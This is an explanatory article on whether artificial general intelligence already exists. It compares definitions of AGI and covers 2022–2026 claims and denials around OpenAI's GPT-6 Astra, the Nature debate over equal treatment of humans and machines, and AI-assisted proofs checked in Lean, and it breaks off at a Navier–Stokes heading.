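# Does human-level AI already exist, and what harm has it done?

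## What would it mean for an AI system to have human-level general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers and company executives disagree about whether any system has it yet, in large part because this definition is vague. People's abilities vary widely, there is no standard list of mental tasks, and "human-level" could mean matching an average adult or matching the best specialist in every field. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others.

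Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that people who disagree about whether AI has reached the human level have different systems in mind. Those who say it has usually mean a system that does well-specified tasks under supervision. Those who deny it mean either a system that could be left to work alone, like an employee with the keys to the office, or superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all mental tasks. This distinction is a useful start, but working alone requires memory, dependability and permission, and a system can have some of these without the others.

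### The systems and how researchers test them

Most of the argument concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a passage of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Predicting text requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out in Musser's article. Someone guessing the last line of a worked physics problem, for example, would need to know some physics.

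An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can carry out a task in many steps.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because high scores leave little room to tell a better model from a worse one. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, introduced a harder exam because models were already scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks.

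A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to a model during a test and carries out its actions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the system must work out for itself. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone judging what a system can do must first decide how much of the surrounding software is part of the system.

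### Generality and level

"Human-level general intelligence" combines two separate measures. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than anyone alive but can do almost nothing else. Search and accounting software is also superhuman and narrow. The first large language models were broad but weak. They would attempt a poem, a recipe or a proof, but often did it badly. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) observes that Google's search engine has been better than every individual human at recalling facts for at least a decade, yet nobody has ever described it as AGI.

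Agüera y Arcas concludes from the breadth of the early language models that they were already AGI. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he tells Musser. In *Position*, which grades AI systems on both performance and generality, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that breadth is not enough, since a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They seem to be right if general intelligence has to be "human-level".

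Neither quantity has a natural end point. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they plan badly. Her argument is a good objection to the idea of a mind equally good at everything. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some minds can handle a wider range of problems than others, and comparing AI with people requires only that claim.

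The inventors of the term also had that claim in mind. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper warning that new technologies could set off an arms race. This is the earliest known use, but the term did not spread from there. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title less provocative than "Real AI". He emailed friends, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

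The editors wanted a contrast with narrow AI, a system that does one kind of task, however well. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers frustrated by projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers it as a pejorative aimed at colleagues with more limited goals, some of which later helped the whole field. That contrast with narrow AI doesn't establish how clever a general system must be, and Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

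For a long time this vagueness mattered little. People who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others, and many researchers expected the same of machines. A reader commenting on the online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* recalls the assumption that any system with the range of today's language models would necessarily be able to do everything else people do on a computer. But the models turned out to be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. As a result, a model can meet one definition of human-level general intelligence and fail another, even though both definitions once described the same imagined machine.

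### Five choices in a definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to settle at least five matters, whether or not they say so.

Definitions of human-level AI differ in which humans they compare the system with. Fletcher and Khan compare Google's definition, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, with Microsoft's, which refers to matching human performance at all tasks. In either definition, "human" could mean the best person at each task, a random person, an average, or humanity as a whole. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge a system's English prose only against people who are fluent and literate in English. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind may have the strictest standard among the heads of the large laboratories. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the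 world is about to change radically*, he wants the full cognitive range of the human brain, which means comparing the system with what human brains in general can do, even if no one person comes close to that range.

Definitions differ in which tasks they include. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a later "coffee test" required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry. Mitchell says common definitions then dropped physical tasks and narrowed to mental ones, and finally to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, uses roughly this last measure in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. These changes made the definition easier to meet, although AI researchers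 have a reputation for making it harder whenever a machine succeeds. OpenAI's charter uses paid work as its standard, which leaves out abilities with no clear price. Definitions also differ in how many tasks they require. A single failure rules a system out if the definition requires "all" tasks, while a definition that requires "most" needs a way to count tasks, and there is no accepted one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition Morris and colleagues discuss, asks for reliability comparable to that of people. This is a demanding requirement because errors add up over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it will finish a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%, though a benchmark of short questions would show a gap of only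 four points between the two systems.

Some definitions also require the ability to learn or to act autonomously. The researcher Murray Shanahan defines AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, so a system with a vast but fixed set of skills would not qualify. Morris and colleagues also require the ability to learn new skills, and to know when to ask for help. They leave the degree of autonomy to the people who deploy the system, so a company could own an AGI and keep a person in charge of every step. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition.

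Finally, definitions differ on whether a system must actually do the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues prefer ability, since law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job. At the other extreme, Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used a much lower commercial bar, an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Money is a poor measure of ability, because a mediocre system with a good sales force could pass such a test, while a brilliant one that its makers gave away would fail. Real use is still valuable evidence because, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, systems often do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

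### One system under different definitions

A system could pass the professional exams in law and medicine but be unable to remember last week's work, so somebody would have to explain the case to it again each morning. The table changes one of the five choices at a time and leaves the other four at their most lenient.

| Choice | The system is AGI if the definition requires | It is not AGI if the definition requires |
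|---|---|---|
| Reference person | the level of an average adult, who would fail these exams | the level of the best specialists, who can do far more than pass |
| Tasks | self-contained mental tasks, with all the facts supplied | paid work that runs over weeks, or physical work |
| Reliability | a pass mark, which allows a good many wrong answers | as few serious errors as a careful professional makes |
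| Learning and acting alone | good work under supervision, after a fresh briefing | learning from experience, or carrying on a case unaided |
| Ability or use | evidence that it could do the tasks | widespread employment or large profits |

The system counts as AGI if every choice in the definition is as lenient as possible, but one strict choice is enough to disqualify it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* names two of the resulting positions. "Weak AGI" reasons at the human level but may lack abilities such as long-term memory, which fits this system well. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer, which this system can't.

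Even the missing memory is debatable, because engineers could add a file to the harness in which the system writes notes each evening and reads them each morning. Lawyers keep files too, so it would be odd to call this cheating. But notes preserve facts better than skill. After a month on contracts, a junior lawyer is quicker and surer in ways she could not fully write down, and a definition that requires learning presumably requires this kind of improvement. On the exam results, Mitchell warns that a machine's score on a test made for people does not show that it can do what a person with the same score could do.

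### Which people should count?

The essay argues that requiring AGI to do anything a human can do on a computer demands more than normal ability, because "anything a human can do" includes what Einstein could do. Almost everyone would fail that test, and possibly everyone, since no one is world-class at everything. People are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a test they fail must be measuring something else. The essay would reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that match the best humans. Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, reports a similar view from Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks in the journal Nature. They argue that AGI need not exceed human ability, and that few people meet the standard of making revolutionary scientific discoveries.

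Some readers of the essay disagreed. One replied that most of what is interesting about humanity is the work of people who can do what others cannot, and that the old warnings about AGI concerned machines with that kind of exceptional ability. Another pointed out that most people do not know the rules of chess, though everyone would expect an AGI to play a passable game, and proposed using the median human after one month of training as the standard. The essay's writer accepted this standard but allowed for whatever training the task requires. This looks like an improvement, since a machine would no longer meet the standard just because most people had never been taught the task.

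There is also a commercial case for a higher standard. A company can sell the same model to a law firm, which compares it with lawyers, and to a hospital, which compares it with doctors. Neither has any reason to care how an average adult would do. Comparing a single system with many specialists at once is therefore fair for someone who wants to know what will happen to jobs, even though no single person could meet that standard. It is less fair as a test of general intelligence, because a lawyer can have general intelligence without knowing any medicine.

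But when a system's abilities are uneven, the choice of reference person settles less than either side tends to assume. The system in the example could outscore most specialists on written tests and still be worse than an average adult at remembering what happened last Tuesday. Changing the reference person doesn't determine whether the system is AGI until someone decides whether that kind of memory is one of the tasks.

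## Who says such systems already exist, and who denies it?

Since about November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, people have been saying that AGI has arrived. Few of them defined the term exactly, and the people who disagree with them do not share a standard either.

### The claims from 2022 to 2026

*2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, a post on an online forum, was an early claim that such systems exist, judged against the intelligence of an average person. The writer pointed to an AI system that scored in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and to others that could draw, compose music or play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The writer suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a large laboratory could reach average human performance on any task if it spent enough.

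Many readers disagreed. One asked ChatGPT to add 237 and 465, and it got the sum wrong every time. Another found that ChatGPT could make a chain of simple inferences and still reach an obviously wrong answer. The rule of thumb was also weak because a separate program for each task is a collection of narrow AIs, and the writer acknowledged that the laboratories were not trying to combine them into one general system.

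Better-known people soon made similar claims. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics accused Microsoft of hype. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the model "still flawed, still limited". In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived.

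Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more guarded. She told the broadcaster CNBC that AI had already become as capable as a human "by some definitions", and gave coding as her clearest example (Tech Newsday, *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says*, January 2026). She added that Claude still could not do many things that people can (Briefly, *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*). AGI requires ability across many fields, and her example covers only one, so it is weak evidence that AGI exists.

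A few weeks later another forum post, *AGI is Here*, listed four criteria for AGI. A system had to think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. The writer thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 met the first three, and that their harnesses were to blame for most of their shortcomings on the fourth. He called this "minimum viable AGI". Readers replied that the models were much weaker outside coding, could not yet carry out tasks longer than about 12 hours of human work, and did not keep learning after training. The writer then conceded that he was not making a rigorous argument. He was frightened and wanted other people to see how far AI had come and to act on it.

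The claim got far more attention on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman told reporters that people might look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the moment when AGI began. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

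Brockman hedged his claim that AGI had arrived. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI itself did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials.

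Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same in March, but then he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed a billion-dollar business as the standard for AGI. Kahn reports that in the same interview Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. His September post included neither a definition nor a caveat.

The AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. An article in The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), agrees about Huang but reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's own definitions, "systems generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society is probably right about Brockman, since the phrase does not appear in the remarks reporters quoted from him.

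Brockman came closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said what mattered was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs, even if it did so by writing notes to itself. That test doesn't specify how well a system has to do these things. He also expected that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would pass "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about other people's opinions, and it could come true without anyone agreeing on what the threshold is.

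### The denials

Gary Marcus complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", a reply the research firm Forrester quotes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. In his view, no one has yet shown that one system can do many unrelated things well.

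Demis Hassabis thinks that AGI does not exist yet but is close. In October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His estimate had been five to ten years in December 2025 and about 2030 in May 2026. In an interview in April he listed what was still missing: the ability to keep learning from experience, better memory, and reasoning that does not fail on simple problems after succeeding on hard ones. This is the most useful of the denials, because researchers can test each item. His dates are less reliable as evidence, because he has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

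Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use enormous computing power for simple questions. It would be more compact than a human being and would have read much less, yet it would learn and reason better. This standard concerns how a system acquired its abilities and how much computing power it uses. Someone asking whether AI can do a lawyer's work could ignore it, but it matters more for predicting how a system will handle a problem unlike anything in its training.

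Ben Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is an odd objection to calling Astra human-level AI, since a system that could do most of what an experienced researcher can do would meet many definitions. The second is a stronger objection, but only if the definition requires more originality than many people have.

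Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, as Information Age reports in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He is very likely right about that, because these systems' abilities are so uneven. Such failures would disqualify Astra as human-level AI only if the definition requires it to match all human abilities, and many definitions don't.

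In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says she does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, her reason supports withholding judgment, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either. It also counts against announcing AGI as an established fact. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark produced Astra's most famous score, also declined to call the model AGI.

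These are individual opinions, and surveys of researchers are scarcer. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question concerned a method, so the figure doesn't settle whether AGI exists, though people often cite it as if it did. A respondent could have doubted that larger models would be enough while expecting some further invention to succeed. The survey is also a year and a half older than Astra, so it is best read as a record of what researchers expected in early 2025.

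### Who gains from the claim

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web. In his September post, Huang also promised that another 400,000 chips would come into use next. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had just called the site "the birthplace of AGI". TechSpot (2026) concluded that Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips, as he had in March. Investors were unimpressed, judging by the full headline of Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, which adds that the market doesn't care.

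OpenAI was planning a stock offering, and a reputation for having built the first AGI would presumably help it sell shares. It also produces much of the evidence about its own model. After the launch, it changed several published results. It lowered Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0%, then restored the first figure. Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised concerns about these changes.

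Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false, and people with similar stakes say different things. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. Hassabis, who works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, says AGI is still two or three years away. These interests are mostly a reason to give little weight to unsupported announcements from either side and more weight to tests run by outsiders.

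For nearly seven years, the term "AGI" also had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models, up to but not including AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, even though OpenAI stood to benefit from that decision, which would have kept its most valuable technology out of the deal.

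Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, under a contract that reportedly included the $100 billion profit threshold. Kahn points out that OpenAI was far from reaching it. In 2025 OpenAI took in about $13 billion in revenue, used up $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030. The threshold makes sense as protection for an investor who feared an early declaration. In October 2025 the companies added another protection by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration.

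OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause in April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, regardless of how far the technology advances, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their agreement. This had little to do with AGI, but the change removed both a motive for declaring AGI too early and the main reason to avoid talking about it loosely. When Brockman said five months later that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement did not affect either company's rights or require a panel to meet.

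### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit itself. The older complaint, against the sceptics, is that the field redrew the boundary of intelligence to exclude machines whenever one mastered something that had seemed to require intelligence, such as chess, Go or conversation. Musser observes that the leading companies are now trying to erase that boundary instead.

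Raising a standard can be reasonable if the old test measured less than people had assumed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell its written conversation from a person's. In the 1960s a simple program called Eliza convinced some people that it understood them, mostly by following fixed rules and asking questions such as "Why do you think that is?" Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, officially passed a Turing test at a competition in 2014. Neither program could do much else. People who dropped the test after seeing those programs had evidence of its limits and were not necessarily protecting human pride.

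Forrester makes the charge against Marcus in particular. Marcus helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage published those tasks at the end of 2024, before that definition and long before Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude a new model. But he does have two standards, and he used the higher one. Walsh's test has a different problem. If any trivial failure is enough, and people may keep looking for one indefinitely, no one could ever be sure that a system had passed.

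OpenAI's record is worse. Its 2018 charter uses paid work as the standard, its contract with Microsoft set a sum of money, and elsewhere it has written of AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". More recently he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. OpenAI could have measured Astra against its own charter at the launch and published the result. Instead, Brockman invited readers to decide for themselves, which left OpenAI without a standard that Astra could fail.

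### From AGI to superintelligence

By the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI were arguing about "superintelligence" instead. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that a company be required to prove its safeguards work before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

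The change of subject does not show that the companies have settled the question about AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people already say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, so for them the subject has hardly changed. The new proposal also leaves much open, including where the first limit should be and who would check that companies obey it.

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Outsiders could check such a score, unlike Brockman's statement in September. But a model's skill at predicting text does not show whether it can remember last week's work or learn a new job, the abilities that Hassabis says are missing.

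## Is humanlike performance enough to show general intelligence?

Most people who announced that AGI had arrived gave little argument for it. Two groups of researchers did argue for it, and both started from what language models can do. Many of their critics accept that the models perform well on tests but deny that this proves intelligence.

### Tasks that nobody trained the models for

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the newest language models were general, even though they still invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Engineers train a narrow system for tasks chosen in advance, and it is limited to those tasks even if there are several. A language model can attempt a task its developers never thought of, because the user can describe it in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. In one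 of the essay's examples, the prompt asks for "equiantonyms" and defines them as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that has not encountered the word before can use the definition to produce "love" and "hate".

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also pointed to the range of topics, tasks and languages the models covered, and their ability to handle images and sound as well as text. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

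They defend a narrower claim than their title suggests. They say that the models are competent at nearly any "information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in words and measure the result. This excludes many uses of human intelligence, such as noticing that a colleague is upset. The ENIAC comparison is only about generality and doesn't show whether the models performed at a human level.

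Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish between two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a system built in a certain way will fail, and is wrong if the system passes a well-designed test. A prescriptive critic says that passing is not enough, because an intelligent system must also be built the right way, for example with explicit symbols and rules of logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that the test should be sufficient, and that if it isn't, somebody should improve it. They admit that many tests need improving, partly because developers often tune a model to the kinds of question on an exam.

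### The argument from equal treatment

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, gave the argument a more careful form in a comment in the journal Nature. It has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We infer this from what they do, since nobody can observe another person's mind directly.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
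4. The best language models now meet that standard.

The second premise relies on inference to the best explanation. If a colleague can discuss physics, write a tactful letter and plan a journey, general intelligence explains these abilities better than a separate trick for each task would. Chen and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to language models, and conclude that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous report, opens with this line.

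Chen and colleagues spend much of their comment arguing that machines should not be held to a higher standard than people. They say that general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It does not require universality, since no person can do every mental task, and no human can control eight arms independently as an octopus can. It also does not require similarity to humans, because the human brain is only one possible design, or superintelligence, because people are generally intelligent without it.

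Johnson describes how Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first, the level of the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that models have reached the first two levels and do not need to reach the third to show general intelligence.

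The first premise is safe unless one agrees with Gopnik that general intelligence doesn't exist. The second and third are less secure, because we don't judge people by their behaviour alone. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour and then allow her to drive for decades, because people who steer well and obey road signs nearly always recognise a child running into the road. We know this from long experience of people, and we can't assume the same of a machine whose abilities are uneven. The same performance is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, and holding both to an equal standard may require many more tests of the machine. This is a particular problem for the fourth premise, because much of the evidence for it comes from exams.

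*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects instead that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Several definitions of AGI also require autonomy or paid work, so someone could accept that language models have general intelligence and still deny that they are AGI under one of those definitions.

### Objections and replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, of which the "stochastic parrot" is the best known. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper; "stochastic" means governed by chance. The objection is that a language model recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them, so it must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new olympiad problems, helped mathematicians prove theorems and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.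 These results are good evidence against the prediction that models must fail on new problems. A weaker version of the objection is that recombination can solve many new problems but eventually reaches a limit. That may be true, but human inventors also recombine existing ideas, so a critic needs to explain where the limit is and why it doesn't apply to people.

A related objection is that language models have learned about words but have no world model, an internal representation that would let them predict what happens when circumstances change. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* answers that the patterns in human language are rich enough to "encode much of the structure of reality". One way to check is to ask about an event that few people have described, such as what happens to a bowl of soup on a car's roof when the driver brakes. A system that had only memorised sentences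 would have trouble with many such questions. Correct answers are evidence of some world model, though not of a complete one. A system could correctly predict what happens to the soup and still misjudge whether a sofa will fit through a door.

Other critics say that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who in later life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech but was no less intelligent. His example shows that someone can use intelligence with very little movement, but not that a mind can develop without a body, because Hawking grew up able to walk, handle objects and play. Still, anyone who already accepts that a model performs well has less reason to care how it acquired the ability. Chen and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that models need far more training data than a child does. They say this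 overlooks what evolution built into the child before birth.

On agency, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They think such a system would be intelligent even though it would never set its own goals. They seem to be right that intelligence doesn't require choosing goals, since an employee who does only what her manager asks may be very clever. But pursuing a goal takes a mental ability that an oracle never has to show, because someone carrying out a long project has to notice when the plan is failing and change it.

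The last major objection is that models hallucinate, meaning they present false information confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases, and that hallucination is becoming less common. The comparison is fair up to a point, because no sensible definition of general intelligence requires never making mistakes. But people often know when they are unsure and say so, which allows others to check. A system that sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong is harder to use, even if it makes no more mistakes than a person.

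### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that Chen and colleagues confuse performance with intelligence. Two systems can give the same answers by quite different means, and only one of them may have the abilities we associate with those answers. Their example is a classic 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few people would conclude from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about human beings.

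They also describe an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025), including Quattrociocchi, that compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. Under identical conditions, people and models often reached the same verdict, but they differed on controversial sources for which the evidence was mixed or incomplete. People frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, and mentioned the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the material they were given explicitly described the evidence as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors call this "epistemia", the substitution of plausible text for an assessment of the evidence.

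This is a good reason not to trust a model's confidence, at least in the models that Loru and colleagues tested, but a weaker reason to think that behaviour cannot reveal intelligence. Expressing confidence and declining to answer are both behaviour, and the experimenters found the difference by examining more behaviour. Likewise, our main reason for denying that the pigeons reason about people is everything else that pigeons fail to do. Both examples show that a narrow test can mislead, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also believe. If a later model expressed doubt whenever a careful person would, this particular evidence would not count against it.

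Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a stronger example from medicine. Gu and colleagues (2025) found that some models stayed accurate on medical tests after losing key inputs, yet became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A doctor who gives the right diagnosis without seeing the X-ray isn't reading X-rays. In such cases the score is real but doesn't measure the ability its name suggests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite AI's modest economic effects, which are better evidence about paid work than about intelligence.

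In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) of the University of Florence objects to judging people and models only by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. But engineers built language models, and know that training adjusts them statistically to predict text. He thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without any need to invoke intelligence.

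But knowing how engineers trained a system is different from knowing how it solves a particular problem. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the original comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Natural selection explains in general terms how the brain came to exist, and nobody concludes from this that brains aren't intelligent. People would presumably still be intelligent even if neuroscientists explained every human thought by the activity of nerve cells. Vannacci would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. No machine could provide such evidence, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. His objection is much stronger when he has a specific rival explanation, such as that a model had already seen the answers, which is a reason to examine individual results carefully.

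The researcher and critic Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, and the philosopher Edward Feser both deny that intelligent behaviour is enough to show understanding. Salvaggio says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that concluding it does know the law requires a further inference. He thinks current systems fall short even of the "as if", because they don't behave as though they value truth, which matters in legal practice. He also thinks the evidence is circular, because engineers train language models to produce text that looks as if a thinking person wrote it, and Chen and colleagues then treat the resemblance as a sign of thought.

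Salvaggio makes an exception for computer code. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same must be true of mathematics, since a proof either holds or doesn't. Unsolved problems also avoid much of the circularity, because developers cannot train a model to imitate a proof that no one has written.

### Has AI made a major discovery?

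When Chen and colleagues published their comment in February 2026, AI had solved some of the open problems on the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted these results. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the proofs mostly came from quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and added that some Erdős problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. That last objection does not apply to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years when an OpenAI model resolved it in May, or to the problems AI systems tackled next, which were among the most famous in mathematics.

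Most of these claims depend on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments in enough detail for a computer to check them. A small part of the software, the kernel, rejects any step that doesn't follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean works by strict rules, unlike the statistical AI models whose proofs it checks. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of a file is the problem that mathematicians care about, so people have to do that.

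#### Navier–Stokes

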